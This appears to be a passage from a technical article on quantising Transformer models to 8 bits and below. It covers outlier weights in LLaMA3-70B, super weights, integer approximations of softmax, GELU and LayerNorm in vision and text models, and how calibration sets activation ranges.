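With a step of 0.73, any weight smaller than 0.37 rounds to zero. If LLaMA3-70B's ordinary weights are about the size of LLaMA2-70B's, none of which exceeds 0.07 in this matrix, every ordinary weight in the output channel that contains the 93 rounds to zero. The channel's output then depends only on the few inputs with huge weights. The same happens in any output channel whose largest weight is above about 18, since its step is then more than 0.14.

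In LLaMA2-70B, LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B, the matrix with the largest rounding error was the first block's K matrix, which computes the keys. Its largest weight ranged from 0.41 to 0.98 across these models, so even there the step was below 0.008. The small steps are therefore not peculiar to the V matrix used in the comparison.

The damage from a few large weights depends on where they are in the matrix. Each row holds the weights for one output channel and has its own scale, so outliers confined to a few rows would reduce precision only in those rows. In LLaMA3-70B, the large weights are in a few columns, where they form what Qin calls "walls" in a plot of the matrix. A column holds all the weights that multiply one input channel, and it crosses every row. One column is only 1/8,192 of this matrix, but its outliers can set the scale of nearly every row.

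Per-token activation scales fail on outlier channels for the same reason. The outliers occur in particular input channels, which cannot have their own scales.

Most models have a different pattern. *ICQuant* (2025) found that in several Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the largest 6.25% of the weights in each row were spread evenly along most rows, except in the matrix that produces the attention output. Such outliers make the quantisation step somewhat larger in every row, but not large enough to round the ordinary weights to zero. The test counted outliers in blocks of 256 weights and expected 16 in each, so one or two enormous weights per row would hardly change the result.

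In LLaMA3-70B, Qin found walls in the Q, K and V matrices of attention and in the gate and up matrices of the feed-forward block. They were prominent only in the first few Transformer blocks. All five matrices take the normalised residual stream as input. The attention output matrix and the down-projection, which take other inputs, had no walls. The large weights therefore seem to belong to particular channels of the residual stream.

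Qin then divided each row of these five matrices in the first, second and fourth blocks into groups of 1,024 weights and gave each group its own scale. This changed only 15 of the model's 560 matrices, but raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 73.4%. Each row has eight groups, and a wall causes coarse rounding only in its own group. The ordinary weights there still lose precision, but the model evidently performs well without some of them. Accuracy was lower with larger groups, especially on the two ARC science tests and OpenBookQA.

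### Huge weights on tiny inputs

Another of Qin's experiments suggests that the model does not need large weights at all. It multiplies the weights for input channel k by a factor S_k and divides that channel's activations by the same factor:

S_k = √(max|A_k| / max|W_k|)

Here max|A_k| and max|W_k| are the largest absolute activation and weight in channel k. Each product of an activation and a weight stays the same, but both maxima become √(max|A_k| · max|W_k|). In the first Q matrix of LLaMA3.1-70B-Instruct, this rescaling reduced the weights in the walls from 60–80 to less than 2.

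By this formula, the activations on those channels were probably no larger than about 0.07. A weight of 80 on an input of 0.05 contributes 4 to the sum, and so does a weight of 2 on an input of 2. The two versions are equivalent in floating point, but in int8 the weight of 80 makes the scale too coarse for the other weights in its row. After the rescaling, W8A8 matched the accuracy of the 16-bit model. Rescaling only the first, second and fourth blocks worked almost as well, which confirms that most of the problem lies in those blocks.

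*Rethinking Channel Dimensions to Isolate Outliers for Low-bit Weight Quantization* (2023) found that the most sensitive weights in LLaMA 2 models often line up with channels that have extreme activations. This makes sense because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. In LLaMA3-70B, by contrast, the walls of large weights harm the model through their size, even though their inputs are small.

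No one knows why training produced the walls. LLaMA2-70B has a similar architecture to LLaMA3-70B, and Meta reports similar data and training methods for LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3.1-405B, but Qin found no such outliers in any of these other models. Normalisation may have given a few channels a very small learned gain, and the weights that follow may have grown to compensate, but Qin did not test this.

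### Why another study called the same model robust

*An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion, describing LLaMA3-70B as significantly robust to different quantisation methods. With SmoothQuant at W8A8, the model's average accuracy on five tasks was 75.3%, the same as at 16 bits.

Their choice of methods explains the difference. All their tests of LLaMA3-70B either divided the weights into groups of 128 or reshaped the matrices before rounding, and either approach limits the damage from walls. They tested plain per-channel rounding on LLaMA3-8B, where 8-bit weights did no harm, but not on LLaMA3-70B.

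SmoothQuant is designed to move outliers from activations into weights, yet it also works on LLaMA3-70B, where the weights are the problem. At the method's usual strength of 0.5, its formula gives essentially the same factor as S_k, so it shrinks the weights wherever they are larger than the activations.

Results at 4 bits support this account, since compensating for rounding errors did not make up for scales that were far too coarse. *KronQ* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. With one scale per output channel, the perplexity of LLaMA3-70B rose from 2.85 to 27.49, while that of LLaMA2-70B rose only from 3.32 to 3.50. When Huang and colleagues used GPTQ with one scale per group of 128 weights, LLaMA3-70B's perplexity rose only from 2.9 to 3.3.

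In July 2026, Lee and colleagues still described these outliers as unique to LLaMA3-70B, and nobody appears to have reported outliers this large in an unrelated model. But few studies publish the largest weight in every matrix, and the grouped formats common at 4 bits would partly hide the problem.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Some models depend heavily on a single weight, called a super weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang et al., 2024) demonstrated this by setting selected weights of LLaMA-7B to zero.

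| Version of LLaMA-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tasks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14 | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight, but with its spike restored | 50.09 | 721 |

All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found were in down-projections, mostly in early blocks, where they help create activation spikes. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight connects inner neuron 7890 to channel 2533, and Li and colleagues traced the model's spike through the same pair. Restoring the spike by hand recovered only about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect the model in other ways.

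A wall makes the scale too coarse for the weights around it, while a super weight harms the model if its own value changes. Ordinary int8 rounding changes that value very little. For example, a super weight one-fifth the size of the largest weight that shares its scale is about 25 steps from zero, so rounding changes it by at most 2%. Models seem to tolerate changes of this size, and Yu and colleagues found that slightly enlarging the super weight could improve accuracy a little.

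Plain W8A8 quantisation, with one scale per weight matrix and one per token, raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity only from 5.68 to 5.83. It raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, more, from 7.51 to 8.70. Keeping only the activation spike at its original precision reduced OLMo-7B's perplexity to 7.80, so most of the damage came from the activations.

Clipping and much lower precision are more dangerous. Clipping large weights gives a finer step but may also clip the super weight, so Yu and colleagues restored it to 16 bits after clipping the others. *Float8@2bits* (2026), a compression method for much smaller files, keeps any down-projection with a detected super weight at 8 bits, which implies that 8 bits are usually enough to preserve it.

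Size is a poor guide to which weights are critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that removing the super weights Yu and colleagues had listed for five models raised perplexity enormously in all of them. Removing the two largest down-projection weights from five other models had no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, where removing two super weights severely damaged the model.

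Removing the largest weights had no effect in five models, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but their search could have missed super weights in those models. Yu and colleagues look for a spike at both the input and the output of the same down-projection, then take the weight that connects them. *Float8@2bits* used this method to screen the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version is one of the five models.

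Mixture-of-experts models also vary in how much they depend on a few weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post from the company Ceramic AI, looked for super weights in several of these models. All had activation spikes, but only Qwen3's mixture-of-experts model stopped producing coherent text when Wesel removed the candidate weights. Those weights were in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's way of balancing work between experts makes them more specialised and harder to replace, but did not train models to test this.

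### Weaknesses that pass to fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually changes an existing model's weights only slightly, so it is unlikely to remove a wall of outlier weights. With the Adam optimiser, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would move it by about 0.1 at most. LLaMA3-70B's largest V weight would have to fall from 93 to below 1 to match the other models that Qin examined. The maximum in LLaMA3.1-70B is almost identical, at 92.5, which suggests that even this new release inherited the outliers instead of developing them independently.

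Super weights also persist through fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found them at the same positions in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA, which learns small additions to selected matrices, and found that the super weights changed by only 0.03% on average. Their result is weaker evidence, because they applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, while most super weights are in the down-projections.

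A developer who fine-tunes a model can therefore inherit a quantisation failure from someone else's training run. Testing the fine-tuned model in 16-bit form would not reveal it. According to Qin, LLaMA3-70B was the most widely used base model on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024, so the problem may have affected many models. Using finer groups in the same 15 matrices also restored the accuracy of the fine-tuned versions that Qin tested.

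## What full-integer conversion adds: softmax, GELU, normalisation and vision models

A Transformer can be almost unchanged by dynamic-range conversion and still fail after full-integer conversion, which also computes softmax, GELU, normalisation and the residual additions in integers with fixed scales.

The most thorough measurements come from image classifiers. A typical vision Transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one token for the final decision, for a total of 197. Most tests use three model families: ViT from Google, DeiT from Meta, and Swin from Microsoft, in which tokens attend only to others in the same small window. The accuracies below are for ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, where random guessing scores 0.1%.

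### One tensor causes most of the loss

In all three families, LayerNorm takes the residual stream as its input. Zhang, He and Zhang (2023), in *Practical Edge Kernels for Integer-Only Vision Transformers Under Post-Training Quantization*, tested how much precision this input needs. They converted the matrix multiplications to 8 bits, computed softmax, GELU and LayerNorm in floating point, and rounded only the LayerNorm inputs, to either 16 or 8 bits.

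| Model | 32-bit (%) | LayerNorm inputs in 16 bits (%) | LayerNorm inputs in 8 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (tiny) | 72.13 | 71.87 | 70.93 |
| DeiT-B (base) | 81.80 | 81.49 | 77.52 |
| ViT-B (base) | 84.54 | 83.67 | 28.51 |
| ViT-L (large) | 85.83 | 85.46 | 3.60 |
| Swin-B (base) | 83.60 | 83.50 | 25.58 |

ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet ViT-B lost 56 points and DeiT-B lost four. The difference must come from how they were trained, although this experiment does not show which part of the training caused it.

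In *FQ-ViT*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already tried plain int8 on the same models. They also rounded softmax outputs and set every range by the smallest and largest values. Their scores of 23.64% for ViT-B, 3.37% for ViT-L and 78.02% for DeiT-B were close to those in the last column, so rounding softmax added little to the damage. The Swin-B scores in the two studies are identical, so they may come from the same code and should not count as independent results.

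Vision Transformers do much better when the residual stream stays in floating point. *PTQ4ViT* (2021) reports that ViT-B's accuracy fell only from 84.54% to 83.89% in a basic W8A8 conversion that left the softmax and normalisation layers unquantised. Larger models tended to lose less, perhaps because they have more weights and activations to absorb the noise. But the largest ViT did worst with 8-bit LayerNorm inputs, so the effect of size can depend on which tensors the software rounds.

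*QuantTune* (Chen, Chao and colleagues, 2024) also excludes softmax and LayerNorm from conversion, but its plain int8 baseline scores far lower, at 3.37% for ViT-B, 33.56% for DeiT-B and 8.74% for Swin-B. The baseline's symmetric ranges explain part of the gap. The software probably also rounds the tensors between layers, so LayerNorm runs in floating point but receives a residual sum that int8 has already damaged. When Chen and colleagues applied PTQ4ViT's method under this stricter scheme, ViT-B scored 10.47%, compared with 84.25% in *PTQ4ViT*, so two conversions that both keep LayerNorm in floating point can evidently be very different.

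### How many levels a softmax row uses

Softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their range needs no calibration. LiteRT's specification fixes the step at 1/256, about 0.0039, and any attention weight below half a step rounds to zero. With 197 tokens, equal attention gives each token a weight of 0.0051, or 1.3 steps. The table shows how this rounding affects three possible rows of attention weights.

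| How one token divides its attention among 197 tokens | Levels used | Tokens rounded to zero | Sum after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 70% to one token, the rest equally | 2 | 196 | 0.70 |
| In proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/197 | 13 | 110 | 0.91 |

In the second row, 196 tokens hold 30% of the attention between them, and rounding removes all of it.

A row can use at most 23 of the 256 levels, including zero, however many tokens it has. To reach 22 different levels above zero, the shares must add up to at least (0.5 + 1.5 + … + 21.5)/256, or 0.95. A 23rd level above zero would take the total above 1.

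Even so, 8 bits seem to be enough for softmax outputs. *PTQ4ViT* tested a format that uses one bit to select a fine or coarse scale and the other seven for the value. The two scales differ by a power of two, so the hardware can align them by shifting bits. Using this format for softmax raised ViT-B's accuracy only from 83.97% to 84.07%. *TR-PTQ* (Levy, Teman and Pugachov, October 2026) argues that attention depends mainly on the order and relative size of the largest scores, so errors in the very small softmax outputs hardly matter.

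At 4 bits, uniform levels do fail. DeiT-T scored 8.69% when Lin and colleagues stored its attention shares in 16 evenly spaced levels. In ViT-L, 98.8% of the shares were below 1/16, so nearly all of them had to fit into one or two levels. Lin and colleagues therefore store the logarithm of each share a:

q = clip(round(−log₂ a), 0, 15)

A share of 0.0015 becomes q = 9, which stands for 1/512, or about 0.0020. The levels get closer together towards zero, and 12 of the 16 now cover the shares below 1/16. Since every level is a power of two, the hardware can multiply a value vector by a share with a bit shift. DeiT-T scored 71.07% with this 4-bit format and 71.61% when the same method used 8 bits.

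Logarithmic levels are coarse for large shares. A share of 0.70 rounds to 0.5, while 0.72 rounds to 1. Zhang and colleagues found that logarithmic levels gave a mean squared error about nine times that of their own 8-bit softmax, which uses evenly spaced levels. They consider this the main reason their integer models scored higher than Lin and colleagues' version.

### Computing an exponential with integers

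A chip without floating point also needs a way to compute softmax in integers. For a linear layer, software can multiply the integers q first and apply the scale s afterwards. This does not work for an exponential, because e^(sq) is not s times e^q.

Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *I-BERT*, solve this with a second-order polynomial. They first subtract the row's largest score from every score, which leaves the softmax result unchanged and makes every input x zero or negative. They then split x into a whole number of steps of ln 2 and a remainder:

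x = −z · ln 2 + p, with p between −ln 2 and 0

e^x = 2^(−z) · e^p

Dividing by 2^z takes only a right shift of z places, so the polynomial has to cover just the short interval of p:

e^p ≈ 0.3585 (p + 1.353)² + 0.344

The largest error is 0.0019, about half of one softmax output step.

If x = −2 and the input scale is 0.01, the stored integer is −200. In these units ln 2 is 69, which goes into 200 twice and leaves −62. The constant 1.353 becomes 135, and the constant 0.344, divided by the output scale of 0.3585 × 0.01², becomes 9,595. The chip computes (−62 + 135)² + 9,595 = 14,924 and shifts it two bits to the right, which gives 3,731. At that output scale, 3,731 represents 0.1338, compared with the exact value of 0.1353. Kim and colleagues keep these intermediate numbers at 32 bits, so their input scale can be much finer than in this example.

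On the GLUE language tests, their integer-only RoBERTa-base averaged 86.3, compared with 86.0 in floating point. But they fine-tuned the model after quantising it, so this result doesn't show how well the same arithmetic would work in post-training conversion without fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also report that both I-BERT and FQ-ViT used floating-point arithmetic to simulate integer operations. When they replaced one operation of DeiT-S at a time with its integer version, run in real 32-bit arithmetic, accuracy fell sharply from 79.51%.

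| Operation replaced | I-BERT version (%) | FQ-ViT version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.10 | 1.83 |
| GELU | 0.14 | None available |
| LayerNorm | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Softmax's final step divides each exponential by the sum of its row, and integer division discards the fractional part. If the exponentials in a row add up to 100,000, an exponential of 3,731 should give 0.037, but integer division gives 0. Shifting 3,731 left by eight bits before dividing gives 9, which stands for 9/256, or 0.035. Shifting it by 20 bits would keep more detail, but the shifted value would be about 3.9 billion, too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Zhang and colleagues use sample images to find how large the sums become, then compress the exponentials to leave room for a suitable shift.

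Full-integer conversion cut the running time of whole models by up to 38.6% on two Apple processors. Converting everything except softmax, GELU and LayerNorm cut it by at most 16.7%, partly because the software had to keep switching between number formats.

### GELU's narrow negative side

GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its output never falls below −0.17, but it has no upper limit. If the largest output is 10, a symmetric int8 scale has a step of 0.079, and the negative outputs share three levels: 0, −1 and −2. A free zero-point reduces the step to 0.040 and gives the negative outputs five levels, including zero. If outputs reach 100, as Wei and colleagues found in RoBERTa, every negative output rounds to zero even with a free zero-point.

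Separate scales for positive and negative outputs solve this, but in *PTQ4ViT* they made little difference to accuracy at 8 bits. ViT-B's accuracy rose from 83.97% to 84.10%, while a smaller ViT's fell from 80.93% to 80.84%.

The function also has to run in integers. If its input is int8, a table with 256 entries can hold every possible answer. Kim and colleagues avoid tables because they take up scarce memory on the chip and can slow it down. Instead they approximate the error function, which GELU contains:

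GELU(x) = (x/2) · [1 + erf(x/√2)]

erf(u) ≈ sgn(u) · [1 − 0.2888 (min(|u|, 1.769) − 1.769)²]

For x = 1, the polynomial approximation of GELU gives 0.837 instead of 0.841, and its largest error is 0.018. A cruder approximation built from straight lines has a largest error of 0.068. On four GLUE tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 92.7 with the polynomial and 92.0 with the cruder version.

Levy and colleagues found that a poor approximation can reduce accuracy more than rounding does. They replaced only the GELU in DeiT-T with the common approximation x · σ(1.702x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and computed the exponential in 4 bits. Accuracy fell from 72.21% to 71.07%. Using a separate constant for each of ten intervals, instead of 1.702 everywhere, raised it to 72.13% at the same precision.

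### Normalisation and the residual additions

Convolutional image networks usually use BatchNorm, whose mean and variance are fixed after training, so software can merge them into the previous layer before conversion. LayerNorm computes a new mean, variance and square root for every token, so it remains a separate operation on the chip.

The square root is not a serious obstacle. Kim and colleagues use an old method that starts from a power of two and repeats

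x ← ⌊(x + ⌊n/x⌋)/2⌋

until x stops falling. For n = 1,000 it starts at 32 and stops at 31, while the exact root is 31.6. They report that it needs at most four rounds for any 32-bit integer.

The range of the inputs is a bigger problem. Lin and colleagues found that the widest channel at the last LayerNorm of Swin-B spanned 622.5, while the median channel spanned 15.5. The spans were 21.6 and 4.2 at the corresponding point in ResNet-152, a convolutional network. A single int8 scale that covers Swin-B's widest channel has a step of at least 2.4, which leaves about seven levels for the median channel. The median channel in ResNet-152 would have about 50.

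Lin and colleagues give each channel c its own power-of-two factor:

x ≈ 2^(α_c) · s · (q − z), with α_c = 0, 1, 2 or 3

The base step s is an eighth of what a single scale would need. In Swin-B it would be about 0.3, so a median channel with α = 0 gets about 51 levels, while the widest channel uses α = 3 and keeps its old step of 2.4. Before computing the mean and variance, the chip shifts each integer q − z to the left by α_c places. All the channels then share the scale s, and the rest of the calculation needs only integers. If M₁ is the sum of the C shifted integers and M₂ the sum of their squares, the standard deviation is

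σ ≈ (s/C) · √(C · M₂ − M₁²)

With these factors, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 23.64% to 83.31%, with all activations still stored in 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues object that the method only delays the need for higher precision, since the shifted integers need up to 11 bits. They prefer to store LayerNorm's input in 16 bits with a single scale, although this takes twice as much memory as storing it in 8 bits with power-of-two factors.

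Higher precision also matters inside LayerNorm. Suppose a converter splits LayerNorm into separate steps and stores the variance in int8. If a 768-channel vector has one spike of 600 and its other values have a variance of 1, its overall variance is about 469. A fixed scale that covers this has a step of 1.8, so for ordinary tokens a variance of 0.9 would round to 0 and a variance of 1 would round to 1.8. Kim and colleagues and Lin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the intermediate results at higher precision.

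Int8 rounding can also erase small residual additions. The two inputs usually have different scales, so the chip rescales both, adds them and rounds the sum to the output's scale. If the residual stream has a step of 0.5 before and after the addition, a block that adds 0.2 to a channel changes nothing, because the sum rounds back to the old level. With a symmetric scale, any addition smaller than 1/254 of the largest value in the range is lost this way. In the language models that Sun and colleagues examined, the middle blocks added values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so int8 could erase most of these additions.

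### TR-PTQ and its rivals

Levy and colleagues use two approximations for all three functions. For an exponential, a small table holds e^a for whole numbers a, and a short series covers the distance Δ from the nearest one:

e^(a + Δ) ≈ e^a · (1 + Δ + Δ²/2)

For −2.3 this gives 0.1008, while the exact value is 0.1003. Their main results omit the Δ² term. The other approximation is a logarithm made of straight-line segments. Together, the two approximations replace softmax's division by S with exp(−ln S), and LayerNorm's division by a square root with exp(−½ ln(σ² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The chip then needs no divider or square-root unit.

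Levy and colleagues calibrated the models on 100 training images and tested them on all 50,000 validation images. The table compares their results with those from plain int8 and the two earlier methods.

| Model | 32-bit (%) | Plain int8 (%) | Lin and colleagues (%) | Zhang and colleagues (%) | Levy and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 72.21 | 70.94 | 71.61 | 71.06 | 71.39 |
| DeiT-S | 79.85 | 75.05 | 79.17 | 78.47 | 79.27 |
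| DeiT-B | 81.85 | 78.02 | 81.20 | 80.73 | 81.40 |
| Swin-T | 81.35 | 64.38 | 80.51 | 80.07 | 80.70 |
| Swin-S | 83.20 | 74.37 | 82.71 | 82.27 | 82.80 |
| Swin-B | 83.60 | 25.58 | 82.97 | 82.65 | 83.18 |
| ViT-B | 84.53 | 23.64 | 83.31 | 81.81 | Not given |
| ViT-L | 85.81 | 3.37 | 85.03 | 84.84 | Not given |

TR-PTQ loses less than one point on every model in its comparison, including Swin-B, which loses 58 points under plain int8. But the comparison leaves out ViT-B and ViT-L, the two models that plain int8 damages most. QUARK, a 2025 chip design that sorts values into groups before quantising them, scored slightly higher than TR-PTQ on four of the six models in Levy and colleagues' own table.

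The methods also convert different parts of the model. Lin and colleagues provide no integer GELU. When Zhang and colleagues added one to their method, ViT-B scored 81.20%. Zhang and colleagues use 16-bit inputs for LayerNorm, and Levy and colleagues run it in 12-bit arithmetic. Every method that works well here gives LayerNorm either extra bits or separate factors for its channels. LiteRT's standard int8 mode offers neither, so the plain int8 column is probably the better guide to what its users can expect.

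Levy and colleagues trace most of LayerNorm's error to its learned gains, while Lin and colleagues attribute it to the inputs. Both may be right, because quantising the inputs to 12 bits instead of 8 makes the steps 16 times finer over the same range, which would remove most of the input error and leave the gains as the main source. A few gains are far larger than the rest, so a scale set by the largest one rounds the others coarsely.

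Quantising LayerNorm cut a language model's MNLI score from 84.57 to 53.48 when the largest gain set the scale. Searching for a better scale raised the score to 83.65. However, the paper's own LayerNorm needs 12 bits, which undermines its broader claim that a few specific flaws, rather than a general lack of precision, cause the damage.

### Hybrids of convolution and attention

Some networks for phones, such as Apple's MobileViT, combine convolutional layers with Transformer blocks. The convolutional part is usually easier to convert because its BatchNorm can be merged into the neighbouring layers, but the Transformer blocks still use softmax and LayerNorm. *Q-HyViT* (2023) proposes a conversion method for these hybrids that adjusts the "bridge blocks" where the two kinds of layer meet.

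Accuracy figures for MobileViT under LiteRT's different schemes are hard to find. The best comparison is Shin's test of the object detector DETR with ONNX Runtime. DETR's score fell nearly as much when only the convolutional half used int8 as when both halves did. Poor ranges in the convolutional half can therefore cause most of the loss in accuracy in a hybrid model.

### Compact text models

In *Quantized Transformer Language Model Implementations on Edge Devices*, Rahman, Abrar and colleagues (2023) tested MobileBERT, a small relative of BERT, on Raspberry Pi computers. They fine-tuned it to judge whether tweets were good or bad for a company's reputation, then applied dynamic-range conversion with TensorFlow Lite, LiteRT's predecessor. Average accuracy was 68.5% at 32 bits and 68.4% at 8 bits, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

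This is the easier scheme, so the result does not show whether MobileBERT would stay accurate after full-integer conversion. Comparable figures for DistilBERT are hard to find under either scheme. DistilBERT keeps BERT's block design with half as many layers, so a full-integer version has to handle the same softmax, GELU and LayerNorm operations. The closest published evidence is for BERT-base, which lost 12 points on average in Bondarenko and colleagues' 2021 test.

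### Encoder-decoder models

Translation models often have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. The decoder gets information about the source sentence through cross-attention, in which its queries attend to keys and values computed from the encoder's output.

User reports seem to be the only evidence on these models under full-integer LiteRT. In *PTQ INT8 via TFLiteConverter*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer describes a model whose BLEU score fell from 23.9 to 0.04 after conversion. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The conversion finished without an error message, but the model repeated the same tokens whatever the input. The developer later saw similar failures in two public models, an English–French MarianMT model and t5-small. In both, the encoder converted without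 problems but the decoder produced nonsense, while the 32-bit versions worked.

The developer suspects that the calibration data exercised only the encoder, which would leave the decoder's cross-attention with unsuitable scales. Nobody in the thread tested this. A run with 16-bit activations could have shown whether precision was the problem, but the target device did not support an operation this mode required. The thread includes no score for dynamic-range conversion, which would have helped to distinguish a fault in the activation scales from one in the weights or the exported model.

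## How calibration chooses the ranges, and how it goes wrong

Full-integer conversion needs a fixed range for every activation tensor. During calibration, the model runs on sample inputs, and a range estimator sets each range from the recorded activations. A converted model can fail because the samples were unsuitable, as the developer of the translation model suspected, or because no range would have worked.

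### Five range estimators

Min-max calibration sets the range to the smallest and largest values recorded. It clips nothing in the sample, but a single extreme value determines the step size for the whole tensor.

A moving average works batch by batch, shifting the limit part of the way towards each batch's maximum, for example by

m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · (largest value in the batch)

If the limit is 2 and one batch contains a value of 20, the limit rises to 3.8 and then falls again. If every batch contains a value of 20, the limit climbs to 20. The method therefore discounts rare outliers but keeps regular ones, and the result depends on the order of the batches.

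Percentile calibration sets the limit so that a chosen share of the absolute values, such as 99.9%, falls within it. Squared-error calibration tries many limits, quantises the recorded values with each, and keeps the limit with the smallest mean squared error. The version in *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries 100 evenly spaced limits.

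The last method also searches, but it compares histograms of the values before and after quantisation. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

where Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of values in bin i before and after. Yuan and colleagues use 2,048 bins. A histogram counts how often values occur and ignores how far each one moved, so a lone outlier has little weight. Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020), in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, a study from NVIDIA, found that KL and percentile calibration both clipped outliers in a layer of ResNet-50 to give the other values finer steps.

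Suppose a record holds 1,000 activations. Of these, 999 are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and one is 20. With symmetric int8, three of the estimators give these results:

| Estimator | Limit | Step | Levels for the 999 ordinary values | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 20 | 0.157 | 27 | 2.06 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2 | 0.016 | 255 | 324 |
| Squared error | 19.9 | 0.157 | 27 | 2.05 |

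The percentile method gives a step ten times finer but turns the 20 into a 2. Squared error hardly differs from min-max, and a short calculation explains why. Take N ordinary values and one outlier of size M, and let L be the highest integer level, 127 for int8. A limit A gives a total squared error of about

N · A² / (12L²) + (M − A)²

which is smallest at

A = M / (1 + N / (12L²))

For int8, 12L² is 193,548, so the method halves the limit only if there is about one outlier per 194,000 values. At 4 bits, L is 7 and 12L² is 588, so the method sets a limit of roughly 7 for the same 1,000 numbers. Clipping therefore helps much more often at 4 bits than at 8.

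Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in convolutional image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 at 4 bits scored 79.6% with min-max, 87.0% with KL and 88.1% with squared error. On ImageNet, MobileNetV2 at 6 bits scored 69.7%, 69.9% and 70.2% with the same three methods.

### Missing values and impossible ranges

Some clipping is normal even with a good calibration sample. If calibration inputs and real inputs come from the same source, then for any given tensor, a new input and the n calibration inputs are all equally likely to produce the largest value. The new input therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the recorded maximum, or about 1% after 100 calibration inputs. BERT-base has 161 activation tensors in Bondarenko and colleagues' version, so at that rate a new text would exceed one or two of the maxima on average. Most of these excesses are small, and serious clipping usually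 occurs only with a kind of input that the calibration sample lacked.

More calibration samples cannot help if no single range suits the tensor. Bondarenko and colleagues chose the best range-setting method for each task from min-max, moving averages and squared error, yet BERT-base still lost 12 points on average. Kaliaperumal's percentile ranges also failed on BERT-base.

To tell the two failures apart, an engineer can set the ranges from the inputs on which the model fails, then run it on them again. If accuracy recovers, the original sample left out something these inputs contain. If the model still fails with both wide and narrow ranges, the tensor needs more bits, separate scales or smaller outliers.

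A per-tensor dynamic scale does half of this test automatically, because it always covers the largest value in the current input. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 13B still lost much of its accuracy with such scales, and neither clipping nor unsuitable calibration samples can explain that loss.

### What the calibration set has to contain

The calibration samples must include whatever causes extreme activations in deployment. In BERT, the largest activations tend to occur at separator tokens. A calibration set of sentences without separators would miss them, and the deployed model would clip the outliers at every separator. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues studied, almost any first token causes a spike, so almost any calibration text will produce one. Other spikes depend on a newline or a start marker, so the samples should use the same tokeniser, template and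 special tokens as real inputs.

Text length can change a percentile range even if the model's outliers stay the same. Suppose each text has two separator tokens, and each token has outliers in two channels of BERT-base, for four outliers in total. A text of 16 tokens has 12,288 values, and the 99.99th percentile excludes about one of them, so the limit falls among the outliers. A text of 128 tokens has 98,304 values, and the same percentile excludes about ten, including all four outliers. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) cites an earlier finding that question-answering accuracy with 8-bit activations varied with the length of the calibration texts.

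Padding has a similar effect. Software often adds padding tokens to short texts so that all inputs have the same length. If a 20-token text is padded to 128 tokens, 84% of the positions hold no text. If the padding activations are small, a limit set at the 99.9th percentile clips about 0.64% of the values at the real tokens instead of the intended 0.1%. Leaving padding out of the calibration samples is also risky if the deployed model always pads its inputs, because the padding positions share the same scale and could have extreme values too. Measurements of this effect are hard to find, so it is worth checking on the model in question.

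If the calibration images are preprocessed differently from the images the model receives in use, the ranges can be useless from the first layer. *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection* (Kumar, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method of preprocessing, which subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the results run from −2.12 to 2.64. If such a model were calibrated on raw pixels from 0 to 255, adjacent int8 levels would be 1 apart. The normalised inputs would then have only four levels, 0 to 3, and every negative value would become 0.

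### Experiments with different calibration data

Yuan and colleagues quantised several convolutional networks 50 times each, using a new random sample of training images each time. The 8-bit MobileNetV2 had an average accuracy of 72.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 points. Its accuracy on individual classes varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 1.44 points among ten classes. They conclude that quantisation can be unreliable for particular classes even when average accuracy is stable.

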